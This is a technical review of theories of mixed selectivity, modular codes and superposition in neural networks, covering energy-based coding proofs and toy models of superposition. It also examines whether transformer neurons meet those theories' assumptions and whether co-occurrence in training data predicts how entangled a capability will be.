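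Another of their tasks shows that learning speed can produce mixing that the task doesn't need. Its first two inputs form an exclusive-or problem, and a third input separates the two classes by a margin of $2\Delta$, so a linear solution exists whenever $\Delta$ is above zero. But according to the analysis, when $\Delta$ is below about 0.82, the network learns a nonlinear solution, with a pathway for each combination of inputs, because that solution is faster to learn.

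The theory predicts that units will mix independent sources in these tasks, but not in every task, because mixing depends on which pathways learn fastest. It also does not imply that the resulting code uses little energy. If learning speed causes the mixing, adding energy penalties and training for much longer might separate units that shared contexts at first. If missing corners cause it, the mixing would remain, because the mixed code is then optimal.

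### Tasks that depend on context

Training on context-dependent tasks can also produce specialised groups of units. Johnston and Fusi (2026), in *When and why modular representations emerge*, report that such groups form only when the network's input is low-dimensional. For example, a network could receive $p$ and $r$ as two numbers, which is a two-dimensional input, or as four units that each signal one combination of their values. A weighted sum of those four units already gives exclusive-or, so the hidden layer has less to compute. This could plausibly explain the result, though the abstract doesn't give a reason.

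A unit that is active in only one context is specialised in their sense but mixed-selective in the energy theory's sense. For example, if it responds to motion in one context and is silent in the other, its activity depends on both motion and context. One paper can therefore report modular units and another mixed units in similar networks, even when their findings about what each unit does are consistent.

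The definitions don't explain the difference from Jarvis and colleagues, who found no unit confined to one context, but the inputs might. Their network received each object on a separate input line, so the input had as many dimensions as there were objects. Johnston and Fusi would expect no specialised groups in that case. Giving the same network a compact description of each object would test this explanation.

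The activation function also affects whether units mix variables. *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* describes recurrent networks that performed many tasks by reusing a few patterns of activity, such as a memory for an angle. When the activation function allowed only positive activity, clusters of units carried these patterns, and disabling a cluster impaired the tasks that relied on it. The units specialised in computations that several tasks shared, as the pathways in Jarvis's networks partly do.

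Johnston and Fusi also find that modular codes speed up the learning of related tasks, while non-modular codes speed up the learning of unrelated ones. Mixing variables may therefore help a network learn functions it will need later. This is hard to test in animals, because nobody knows their future tasks, but easy in a model, where the experimenter controls every task.

### Where the explanations disagree

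The four explanations make different predictions when an experimenter changes only the data, the task, the noise or the length of training. The table assumes that the network has enough units.

| Situation | Missing corners | Readout | Noise | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corners occur, and the task is to report each source | Separate | No reason to mix | Mix, if a decoder uses the whole pattern | Whichever solution is learned first |
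| Same task, one corner removed | Mix | No reason to mix | Mix, as before | Changes only if learning speeds change |
| All corners occur, and the task needs exclusive-or | Mix, since the answer is a dependent source | Mix | Mix | Mix, if shared or combined pathways are faster |
| First situation, with more noise | No change | No change | More benefit from mixing, until errors are unavoidable | No clear prediction |
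| First situation, with energy penalties and much longer training | Separate | No reason to mix | Mix, if noise remains | Early mixing may disappear |

The second row is the clearest test of the range theory. Networks trained on the what-where task with corners removed from the data mixed variables, as the theory predicts. In the third row, the theories differ only on how units mix, not on whether they do.

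Recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the parietal cortex involved in eye movements, come close to the case in the first row. Monkeys sorted moving patterns into two categories and, on some trials, made an eye movement unrelated to the category. All four combinations of category and eye-movement target occurred, and the task required no nonlinear function of the two. Of the 61 neurons that Johnston and colleagues analysed, 40 were tuned to at least one variable alone and 31 to at least one combination. Neither missing corners nor an immediate need for a nonlinear readout predicts those 31 neurons. The reliability explanation predicts them, but so does the idea that the area maintains mixtures for use in other tasks. An unrecorded variable could also account for some of them.

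Bats provide clearer evidence because their code changes during flight. Johnston and colleagues describe recordings of neurons that represent the horizontal and vertical direction of the head. More neurons combined the two angles during fast manoeuvres, when there is little time to average out noise, and more represented a single angle on long, steady flights. The noise account predicts a shift in this direction, since mixing matters most when there are few spikes and a finer single-variable code is more useful when there is time to read it. The range theory could explain the shift only if the two kinds of flight counted as separate datasets and the steady flights covered more of the extreme combinations of angles than the manoeuvres.

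## What happens when there are more variables than units?

The theorems on modular codes assume more units than sources. If there are fewer, no linear readout can recover every source. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a lower bound of $(d-m)\sigma^2$ on the total squared error of any linear readout, for $d$ uncorrelated sources of variance $\sigma^2$ and $m$ units. A network reaches this bound by representing $m$ sources perfectly and predicting the mean for the rest, so representing more than $m$ sources does not reduce a linear network's total error.

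*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) treats this as a pigeonhole problem. When there are more features than neurons, each feature cannot have its own neuron, so some neurons have to respond to several features unless the network leaves some features out. Trained networks both mix features and leave some out, and the balance depends on how rarely the features are active, how much each one matters and which ones occur together.

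### Superposition and a toy model of it

In superposition, a network stores more sources than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions. A source's direction is the list of its weights in all the units. In the mixed code $C$ and $D$, position has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and reward has (−0.6, 0.8). These directions are perpendicular, so $C$ and $D$ are mixed-selective units without superposition.

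Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks in which superposition appears. Each source $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. A narrow linear layer computes $h = Wx$, and the same weights, followed by a ReLU, read the sources back:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}h + b).$$

Training minimises the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x_i')^2$, averaged over the data, where $I_i$ is the importance of source $i$.

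Because the model has no penalty on activity or weights and $h$ can be negative, rotating all the directions together changes neither the outputs nor the error, so it is arbitrary whether a unit responds to one source or several. The model determines only the lengths of the directions and the angles between them.

### Two sources in one unit

Suppose two independent sources each equal 1 on 1% of inputs and 0 otherwise. One unit stores $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the readouts are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ for the first source and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$ for the second.

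| Active sources | Share of inputs | $h$ | Readouts | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 98.01% | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0.99% | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.99% | −1 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.01% | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2 |

Sharing the unit gives an average error of 0.0002. If the unit stored only $x_1$ and the network always reported zero for $x_2$, the network would be wrong on 1% of inputs and its average error would be 0.01, which is 50 times as large. In general, if each source is active with probability $p$, sharing the unit gives an error of $2p^2$. Dropping a source and guessing its average gives an error of $p(1-p)$, so sharing has the lower error when $p$ is below one third.

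This gain depends on the ReLU. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout of $h$ recovers exactly half the variance of each source, however rare the sources are. Its total error is 0.0099, the same as for dropping one source. An experimenter using a linear probe on this unit would conclude that it half-represents both sources, although two ReLUs recover about 99% of the variance of each.

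*Spectral Superposition* (2026) states that modifying one feature in superposition inevitably perturbs others. This is true of linear edits to this unit, since rescaling $h$ affects both sources. Sharing a unit makes removal harder, but replacing $h$ with $\max(0,h)$ still removes almost every trace of $x_2$ and leaves the readout of $x_1$ unchanged on every input.

### Sparsity, importance and the sharing of a budget

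When Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five sources of unequal importance in two units, the arrangement depended on how often the sources were zero. When the sources were always active, the networks gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each source was zero 80% of the time, the networks stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions, as in the worked case. At 90%, they stored all five, with the directions forming a pentagon.

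Neighbouring directions in a pentagon have a positive overlap, so one active source also raises the readouts of its neighbours. A negative bias on the outputs can cancel this, but it also shrinks the true signal, so the pentagon is worthwhile only when the sources are active rarely enough.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) calls a network's representation partial if the network stores more sources than it has units but not all of them, and full if it stores every source. In that paper, all sources are equally important. When importance varies, the question becomes how much capacity each source gets.

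Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure the room given to source $i$ by its capacity,

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i\cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2},$$

where $w_i$ is its direction. Capacity is 1 for a source perpendicular to all the others, 1/2 for each member of an opposite pair and 2/5 for each corner of a regular pentagon. The capacities never add up to more than the number of units. At the optimum, a little extra capacity would lower the error equally for every source that shares a dimension. A source gets a whole dimension if its benefit is still above that common level at full capacity, and none if its benefit is below that level from the start.

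They solved this exactly for a network with squared activations that has to compute $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of source $i$ and the sources are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The result depends on the kurtosis $k$, the average of $x_i^4$, which is large for sources that are rarely far from zero. For $k$ above 3,

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{t} - \frac{2}{k-3},$$

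with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. The threshold $t$ takes whatever value makes the capacities add up to the number of units.

For example, suppose a network has two units and four sources with importances 3, 1, 1 and 0.1, each with a kurtosis of 11. (A source has this kurtosis if it is zero ten times out of eleven and otherwise takes one of two opposite values.) The threshold is then about 1.67, and the capacities are 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The most important source gets its own dimension, the two middle ones share the other, and the network drops the last.

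When $k$ is 3 or less, as for uniform or Gaussian sources, no source shares a dimension with another. The network gives each of the most important sources a whole dimension and drops the others. The exact threshold is specific to this model, which computes a single number from the sources instead of storing them. But sparse sources also share dimensions more readily in Elhage's model.

### What correlation does to the geometry

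The two-source example shows why correlation matters. Suppose each source is still active on a share $p = 1\%$ of inputs, and both are active on a share $q$. The code $x_1 - x_2$ is wrong only when both are active, so its average error is $2q$. The alternative code stores $x_1 + x_2$ and reports half of it for each source. It is exact when both or neither are active and has an error of 1/2 when only one is, so its average error is $p - q$.

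| How often the second source is active when the first is | Error of $x_1 - x_2$ | Error of $x_1 + x_2$ | Error of dropping one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 |
| 1% (independent) | 0.0002 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| One time in three | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0099 |
| 90% | 0.0180 | 0.0010 | 0.0099 |
| Always | 0.0200 | 0 | 0.0099 |

Opposite directions suit sources that are rarely active together, and a common direction suits sources that usually are. But if a unit stores only the sum of sources in a common direction, its value doesn't show which source was active, so no later edit can delete one and keep the other.

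Elhage and colleagues found the same preferences in networks with two units. Sources that were never active together took opposite directions. With two pairs of sources that were always active together, the members of each pair took perpendicular directions. With three such pairs, this arrangement no longer fit, and the members of each pair lay side by side. When the sources were active more often, the pairs merged one after another, until the network stored only the sum of each pair, not the difference.

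They also trained a network with ten units on two groups of ten sources, where all the sources in a group became active together. The directions were nearly perpendicular within each group and overlapped between groups, which were rarely active at the same time.

### The same sources with enough units

The range theory and the toy model can predict different codes for the same correlated sources. If all four corners occur, the range theory predicts separate units, however strong the correlation. The toy model predicts perpendicular directions if there are enough units, but otherwise it predicts that strongly correlated sources will merge, because rare corners hardly change its average error.

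The two theories also differ on sources that are never active together. In the toy model these are the best sources to share a unit, because the code $x_1 - x_2$ then makes no errors. In the range theory they have a missing corner, but mixing them saves energy only if each is active more than a quarter of the time. This is because the best mixture is a unit that is active only when neither source is, and its activity energy is $1 - 2p$, compared with $2p$ for two single-source units. The earlier three-point dataset is this case with $p = 1/3$, once both sources are relabelled, and its best code does mix. Two sources that are each active 1% of the time keep separate units if enough units are available, and otherwise share one.

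### Correlations from real text

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, used words as sources instead of artificial ones. They recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in each of about 1.6 million passages of text, then trained Elhage's network to store these records in a few hundred to a thousand units. The sources are known exactly, but they are correlated as they are in real writing.

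Overlap between directions often helped the network reconstruct words. The readout of a word combines its own signal with contributions from every other active word whose direction overlaps with it. If those words usually occur with it, their contributions move the readout toward the correct value. For example, "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". "Beatles" was almost unrecoverable when it was the only active word, but in real passages the network recovered more than half of its variance. Other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". In passages with similar words but no "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed false positives.

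The twelve months formed a circle that matched their correlations, since January occurs with February more often than with August. A linear readout recovered the months with an $R^2$ of 0.98, even though no two were perpendicular. This is consistent with the limit on linear readouts, which applies to uncorrelated sources. Correlated sources vary mostly along a few common patterns, and a network needs only enough units to represent those patterns.

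The researchers saw a transition between the two kinds of sharing in a smaller experiment with twelve sources whose correlations form a ring. With fewer than six units, the ReLU network reproduced the ring, as a linear network does. With six to ten units, it arranged the sources in opposite pairs, and with twelve, it gave each source its own direction. In the text network with 800 units, the 522 most frequent words passed the test for linear recovery, and 4,073 others needed a nonlinear readout.

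Weight decay strengthened the sharing between correlated words. Clusters of related words were clear with 200 units, faded with 800, and came back with 800 when the researchers added weight decay. Storing $d$ sources in directions of length 1 takes a total squared weight of about $d$, while storing $m$ common patterns takes only $m$. In the range theory, weight energy instead favours perpendicular codes. There, the network has to recover every source exactly, so it can't reduce its weights by discarding the differences between correlated sources.

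Prieto and colleagues do not explain mathematically when each kind of sharing prevails, and each of their networks uses the same weights for storage and readout. But their results show that two sources can overlap because they occur together, which the usual picture of overlap as noise leaves out.

### What the network gives up

A code with too few units cannot recover every input exactly. In the worked case, $h$ is 0 when both sources are active and when neither is, so no readout can distinguish these inputs. Recovery also fails on some inputs when two units store three sources in directions 120° apart. If only one source is active, ReLU readouts recover it exactly. If two are equally active, the readouts give half of each one's value, and if all three are equally active, $h$ is zero.

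When a layer has more sources than units, how well they can be recovered depends on how many are active at once. Shi and colleagues compare how many units two kinds of decoder need to recover any $k$ active sources out of $d$. With suitable directions, about $k\log(d/k)$ units are enough for exact recovery if the decoder searches for the sparsest set of sources that explains the activity. A single linear readout needs a number of units nearly proportional to $k^2$ to keep the error small on every such input. Both numbers grow only with the logarithm of $d$, so a layer can hold far more sources than it has units if few are active at a time. These results assume well-chosen directions, which a trained network may not have found.

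### Is there a theory of both regimes?

There doesn't seem to be a theory yet that combines energy costs with a shortage of units. The range theory includes nonnegative activity and energy costs, but it requires a linear readout and enough units for the variables. The toy model has fewer units than variables and a nonlinear readout, but no energy costs.

In the worked case, a penalty on activity can change whether two sources should share a unit. If activity can't be negative, the shared unit has to be $x_1 - x_2 + 1$, which equals 1 on 98% of inputs. Its mean squared activity is 1.02, compared with 0.02 for two single-source units. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the activity penalty relative to squared error. At these activity levels, sharing beats dropping one source only if $\alpha$ is below about 0.0096. A network could lower the activity and enlarge its readout weights to compensate,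 but then a weight penalty would apply. An activity penalty therefore discourages this kind of superposition, and a strong one could lead a network to drop sources that the toy model would store.

The closest experiment is by Elhage and colleagues. Their network had ten sources and five hidden units, with a ReLU that kept activity from going negative but no energy penalty. When sources were active at least half the time, each unit held one source. When they were active 5% to 8% of the time, every unit mixed sources, and below about 4%, each source used a different one of the ten possible pairs of units. The researchers trained 1,000 networks for each setting and showed only the best, so a typical run may be less tidy. They also warn that the hidden ReLU has no useful function in this task, and that training bypasses it where possible.

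The proofs in *Convex Efficient Coding* rely on convexity, which is lost when the number of units is limited, because that limits the rank of the similarity matrix. The paper suggests limiting the sum of the matrix's singular values instead. For a similarity matrix, that sum is the total squared activity, which the loss already penalises. The replacement would therefore limit that total rather than the number of units, and might reveal little about a real shortage. The paper's other remedy is to solve the problem without a limit and check that the solution needs few units, which can't help when there are fewer units than sources.

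A mixed unit alone is not enough to identify which regime a network is in. Shi and colleagues describe models that have enough units for every source, but whose random starting weights put several sources in one unit, where they remain after training. One check is to retrain the network with more units on the same data. Mixing should decrease if a shortage of units caused it and remain if a missing corner caused it.

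## Do ReLU networks and transformers meet the theory's assumptions?

A network can fall outside the theory even if it has enough units. The exact results about modular codes depend on seven assumptions. The small networks in the theory's own experiments were designed to satisfy most of them, but transformers, the networks behind current language models, satisfy few of them completely.

A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a network with one hidden layer. Researchers call the MLPs' hidden units neurons, and these are the natural counterpart of the theory's units.

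| Assumption | Small ReLU networks with energy penalties | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit's activity is a linear function of the sources | Need not hold | Roughly right for sources that are usually absent, wrong for some graded ones |
| Activity is never negative | Holds | Holds for squared-ReLU neurons, fails for gated neurons and the residual stream |
| Activity has a cost | Holds | Fails in ordinary training |
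| Weights have a cost | Holds | Holds in part, through weight decay |
| Sources are bounded | Holds by construction | Probably harmless for sources that are usually absent |
| There are more units than sources | Holds | Probably fails |
| Training reaches the best code | Holds approximately | Unknown, with no guarantee |

### The error in the published proof

Jacob Zavatone-Veth spotted the error that led Whittington and colleagues to add the linearity assumption to their Theorem 2, which covers units that receive only mixtures of the sources. The published proof inferred the units' activity from the observations by inverting the readout, which recovers only the part of the activity that affects the readout. If there are more units than sources, activity can also vary in ways that cancel out in the readout, which the proof ignored. A nonlinear network can use this extra variation to keep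 activity nonnegative more efficiently than with a bias.

Their counterexample has two independent sources, $e_1$ and $e_2$, each uniform between −1 and 1. Define

$$u = \frac{e_1+e_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{e_1-e_2}{\sqrt2},$$

and let four units compute $\max(0,u)$, $\max(0,-u)$, $\max(0,v)$ and $\max(0,-v)$. Subtracting the second unit from the first gives $u$, and subtracting the fourth from the third gives $v$, so a linear readout can recover both sources exactly. Every unit responds to both sources. At most one unit in each pair is active at a time, so the summed squared activity is always $u^2+v^2 = e_1^2+e_2^2$, which averages 2/3.

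The total squared readout weight is 4. For linear codes with that weight, the lower bound in the corrected theorem is

$$\left(\tfrac13+1\right)\frac{2^2}{4} = \tfrac43 ,$$

so the mixed code uses half the energy of the best linear one. Whittington and colleagues also prove that no nonnegative code with this readout weight can use less than 2/3. They compare each input with its mirror image, in which both sources change sign. The readout has to produce opposite outputs for the two, so the two activity patterns must be some distance apart, and the squared distance between two nonnegative patterns is never more than the sum of their energies.

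### A tie between mixed and separate units

The counterexample shows that a mixed code can beat every linear code, but it doesn't show that mixing helps. Whittington and colleagues do not compare their code with a rectified code that keeps the sources apart. Such a code, with units $\max(0,e_1)$, $\max(0,-e_1)$, $\max(0,e_2)$ and $\max(0,-e_2)$, has the same squared readout weight as theirs and the same activity energy, 2/3. Any other rotation gives the same result. If the network receives the sources directly, the squared incoming weight is also the same for every rotation, at 4.

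So in this example mixed and separate units have the same energy. In a linear code, separate units have lower energy only because of the biases, and these rectified pairs have no biases. Whittington and colleagues' ReLU networks still separated uniform, independent sources, which the energy argument alone does not explain.

Other sources can break the tie. Suppose unit $j$ has root-mean-square activity $a_j$ and a readout direction of length $\ell_j$ before any rescaling. If each unit's strength can be adjusted freely, the lowest activity energy for a total squared readout weight $K$ is $(\sum_j a_j\ell_j)^2/K$. The table uses this formula with $K = 4$. The linear and mixed entries in its first row are published results, and the other figures are new calculations.

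| Two sources | Separate units, linear | Separate units, rectified | Mixed units, rectified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from −1 to 1, independent | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Values −1 and 1, independent | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Values −1 and 1, correlation 0.96 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| Each 1 on 1% of inputs and otherwise 0, independent | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0114 |

In the last three rows, each mixed unit fires for a single combination of source values.

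In the third row, the four combinations have the familiar frequencies of 49%, 1%, 1% and 49%. All four occur, so the best linear code is modular. But a ReLU network can use a mixed code that gives each combination its own unit. The units for the two rare combinations hardly ever fire, which cuts activity energy by 36%. A penalty on incoming weights works against the mixed code. If the network receives the sources directly, the mixed code has the lower total loss only when $\lambda$ is below about 0.14. The energy saving may partly explain why added correlation somewhat lowered the modularity scores in Dorrell and colleagues' nonlinear networks, even when every combination was present.

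In the last row, by contrast, the mixed code uses about 14% more activity energy than separate units for two independent sources that are usually absent.

### When one source takes two units

A pair such as $\max(0,e_1)$ and $\max(0,-e_1)$ is an ON-OFF code, in which one unit signals that a variable is high and the other that it is low. Neurons in the retina work this way. *Convex Efficient Coding* finds the point at which splitting a source like this stops saving energy. For a source $I$ that is never negative, the best nonnegative code with a linear readout uses a single channel when

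$$P(I=0) > \frac{\langle I\rangle^2}{\langle I^2\rangle},$$

and otherwise it splits the source into ON and OFF channels. (A channel can consist of several copies of the same unit.)

If one unit's activity is proportional to $I$, raising its cut-off slightly above zero makes it fire less whenever the source is present. But a second unit then has to signal values below the cut-off, so it fires a little every time the source is absent. If the source is absent often enough, the second unit's added activity outweighs the first unit's reduction. For a source that is uniform between 0 and 1 when present, this happens when it is absent more than 3/7 of the time, or about 43%. *Convex Efficient Coding* uses the result to explain why dense codes in the retina split variables while sparse codes in the cortex do not.

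Most things a text can mention are absent from most passages, so one rectified unit proportional to the source should be the most efficient code for each of them. The linearity assumption is roughly right for such sources, at least when each is considered alone, but it is wrong for some graded quantities. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined how Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, tracks the number of characters since the last line break. Of eight learned detectors in one layer, each with its peak response at a particular character count, seven each followed the response curve of a single neuron. These neurons respond most at particular positions in a line, much as place cells do on a track, so their responses are not linear functions of the count.

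### Neurons that can be negative

A ReLU unit's output is never negative, but many language models use other activation functions. The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, can go as low as about −0.17. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that methods relying on exact zeros do not apply directly to modern language models.

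*BitSparse* (2026) reports measurements on two exceptions, which meet the nonnegativity assumption exactly because their neurons square the output of a ReLU. In Nemotron-H-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, 92.7% of the neurons' activations were zero on average. In a much smaller GPT-style model, the share rose from about 50% at the start of training to 82%.

Gated neurons fail it by a wide margin. A gated neuron computes $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, where $g$ and $u$ are two different weighted sums of the residual stream and $\sigma$ is a function similar to a ReLU. Since $u$ can be negative, so can $a$. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, and

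$$gu = \tfrac14\big[(g+u)^2-(g-u)^2\big].$$

The neuron is therefore strongly positive for inputs along one direction and strongly negative for inputs along another. Shabalin and Piotrowski find that the two directions are nearly perpendicular and that the neuron's positive and negative activations contribute in opposite directions to the residual stream. They count each gated neuron as two nonnegative units, one per sign.

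An ON-OFF code uses two neurons for one source, whereas a gated neuron can represent two unrelated directions, one with each sign. Its activation can't be positive and negative at once, so it is best suited to sources that rarely occur together, as in the shared unit $x_1 - x_2$ in the toy model of superposition. Researchers applying the theory to a gated model should therefore score each sign separately, because a neuron with one clear meaning per sign would look mixed if they pooled the two.

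The residual stream fits the theory's assumptions less well. Its entries can be positive or negative, and no activation function acts on them one at a time. Before each attention step and each MLP, models such as Llama 3 divide the stream by its root-mean-square size, which treats all directions alike. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's output and total squared weight essentially unchanged. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect single coordinates of the stream to match single sources.

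In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of coordinates in Llama 3.1 8B that could control whether the model chose a singular or plural verb. Sets of neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates of the MLPs' outputs, which the MLPs add to the residual stream. The researchers suggest this is because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status that the output axes lack. This explanation doesn't require an energy cost, so the result supports only the theory's account of the activation function's role.

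### Penalties on activity and weights

Whittington and colleagues note that penalties on weights are common in machine learning, while penalties on activity are much less common. A language model trained with weight decay alone therefore lacks the activity penalty that favours separate units in the theorems.

Some researchers do add an activity penalty. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes models trained with a penalty on the absolute size of MLP activations. This is the power-1 penalty, for which Dorrell and colleagues could prove only that the modular code is no worse than a mixed one. At the recommended strength, more than 30% of the neurons stayed inactive for an entire training step of over a million tokens, without any evident loss of performance, and stronger penalties inactivated more. Part of the reduction in activity therefore came from leaving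 neurons unused. An inactive neuron depends on no source, so it isn't mixed, but it leaves fewer neurons to represent the sources.

The high share of zeros in the squared-ReLU models isn't a substitute for a penalty either. Each neuron fires for few tokens, but those tokens could still have nothing in common.

Weight decay in a transformer also differs from the theory's weight penalty. In the theory, a network that lowers its activity has to raise its readout weights, so penalizing those weights helps stop activity from shrinking. A transformer that rescales the residual stream before every step could halve everything it writes into the stream without changing its predictions, so the penalty on its readout weights does less to prevent this.

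### Bounded sources, ample units and a global optimum

The theorems assume that every source has a lowest and a highest value. Any finite dataset satisfies this, but the assumption still matters. Suppose two independent sources each follow a bell curve. In a million samples, each will reach about 4.9 standard deviations below its mean. So will a mixture with weights 0.8 and −0.6, because it follows the same bell curve. The mixed unit needs no larger bias than a pure one, so minimizing energy doesn't favor separate units. The missing corner, where both sources are at their lowest, would occur less than once in a trillion samples.

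Sources that are usually zero avoid this problem. The bias only has to cover the extreme nearer to the mean, which for these sources is their usual value of zero. A long upper tail therefore matters less.

Whether a transformer has enough neurons depends on how many sources it represents, which nobody knows. Shabalin and Piotrowski have some evidence of a shortage. They looked for units that respond to each of 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best unit in a much wider network trained to imitate the MLP fired most strongly on the phrase. The figure for single neurons was close to zero, but it was 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has many more neurons because it divides its MLPs into separate experts. The researchers are unsure, though, whether the original model represents all the phrases that the wider network detects.

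The last assumption is that training finds the best code. The convexity result in *Convex Efficient Coding*, which rules out inferior local optima of the similarity matrix, also covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer and penalised weights, but it requires more units than data points. An MLP in Gemma 3 4B has only 10,240 neurons, while one training step of a language model can involve more than a million tokens. The result also does not cover networks with many layers, such as transformers. Training was far easier for the theory's own networks. For example, Whittington and colleagues' network with one hidden layer had 2,450 parameters and trained for 300,000 updates on a problem with six sources. A language model may learn some mixtures early because they are quick to learn, and then keep them, as Jarvis and colleagues' networks did.

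### How specialised are transformer neurons?

The theory makes no firm prediction for language models because so many of its assumptions are in doubt. Researchers have long believed that most neurons in these models are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. Saha and colleagues say that most transformers show pervasive mixed selectivity, but for this they cite only a study of recurrent networks and Rigotti and colleagues' recordings from monkeys. Two papers from 2026 suggest that neurons in language models are more specific than researchers have believed.

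Arora and colleagues fixed all neurons outside a chosen set at their average activity and checked whether the model still ranked the right verb higher. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce its behaviour almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoders re-express a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, and about as many of these features were needed to do the same. In a second test, the model answered 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Changing the activity of one neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

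The experiment shows that a few neurons control each behaviour, not that each neuron serves only one behaviour. The same 200 neurons might take part in many other tasks. Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons by hand from the circuits in the second test, and picked the 23 neurons in their main example from 257 by reading automatic descriptions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured how often the features learned by 13 transcoders correspond to single neurons. Transcoders are wide networks trained to imitate an MLP with only a few features active at a time. Shabalin and Piotrowski called a feature a neuron feature if its input and output weights both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features accounted for 58% of feature activations in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) and 83% in the largest (27 billion). In early layers the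 share was often close to zero.

This pattern resembles the one in Whittington and colleagues' deep networks with cubed inputs, where early layers mixed the sources and later layers separated them. But the low share in early layers could partly reflect how transcoders learn. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started a transcoder's input weights at the directions of the neurons, 92% of its features were aligned with a neuron after training, compared with 11% from a random start.

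Training the same transcoder twice with different random seeds gives stronger evidence. Features that appeared in both runs were usually neuron features. Even in a transcoder with a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, which is close to the MLP's 20,480 neurons when each sign counts separately. This suggests that the neurons are the most reliable units in these layers, although it doesn't show that each has a single meaning.

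How neurons compare with transcoder features depends on how strongly the neurons fire. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated score that measures how easily the texts that activate one unit can be told apart from those that activate others. On the texts that activated them most, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. When the sample covered a neuron's whole range of activity, neurons scored noticeably lower than transcoder features. A typical neuron feature also fired only about a third as often as its neuron, so the neuron was active in many contexts that the feature left out.

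Their example of the colour red shows neurons mixing meanings in the rest of the range. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", no single neuron in the layer they studied stands for the colour. Instead, three neurons that each have several meanings are active together, and transcoder features that combine two to four neurons pick out red more cleanly. The linear theory cannot describe a neuron that is specific when it fires strongly and mixed when it fires weakly, because a linear unit weighs its sources the same way at every level of activity.

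## Can co-occurrence in the training data predict how entangled a capability will be?

The theory of modular codes fits language models only loosely, but it suggests that a developer could predict entanglement before training by counting which capabilities appear together in the corpus and which never appear apart. The evidence supports part of this idea. Capabilities that overlap more inside a model are harder to remove cleanly, and properties of the texts predict some of the damage that removal causes. But studies so far have measured similarity, frequency and co-occurrence, not the missing combinations that matter in the theory, such as one capability never appearing without another.

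### Capabilities as sources

We can apply the theory by treating each capability as a source that is 1 for a text in the corpus if predicting that text well requires the capability, and 0 if it doesn't. For any two capabilities, a text can require both, only the first, only the second, or neither. Most texts don't require any given specialised capability, so "neither" always occurs, and the best code depends on which of the other three combinations occur.

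You can't predict how entangled a capability will be by counting how often it appears with another. In each of the four imaginary corpora in the table, 10% of texts require a general skill and 1% require a specialized one.

| Pattern | Both skills | General only | Special only | Correlation | Best linear code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.9% | 0 | Separate |
| Frequent co-occurrence | 0.9% | 9.1% | 0.1% | 0.27 | Separate |
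| Nested | 1% | 9% | 0% | 0.30 | Mixed |
| Never together | 0% | 10% | 1% | −0.03 | Separate |

In a nested pair, every text that needs the special skill also needs the general one. The second and third rows have almost the same correlation, but the best code mixes the two skills only for the nested pair.

The last row also lacks a combination, since its sources are never active together, but sources this rare still keep separate units. For rare skills, the missing combination that matters is the one in nesting, where the special skill never occurs without the general one. This lets a unit subtract the special skill from the general one without going below zero.

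### A nested pair of skills

Let $g$ be the general skill and $h$ the special one, with the frequencies in the third row, which are illustrative rather than measured. A unit that computes $g - h$ is active only when a text uses the general skill without the special one, so its mean squared activity is 0.09. Separate units for $g$ and $h$ have mean squared activities of 0.10 and 0.01, a total of 0.11. The inequality of Dorrell and colleagues therefore fails, and the best code at least partly mixes the skills. The same holds for any nested pair, however rare the special skill is.

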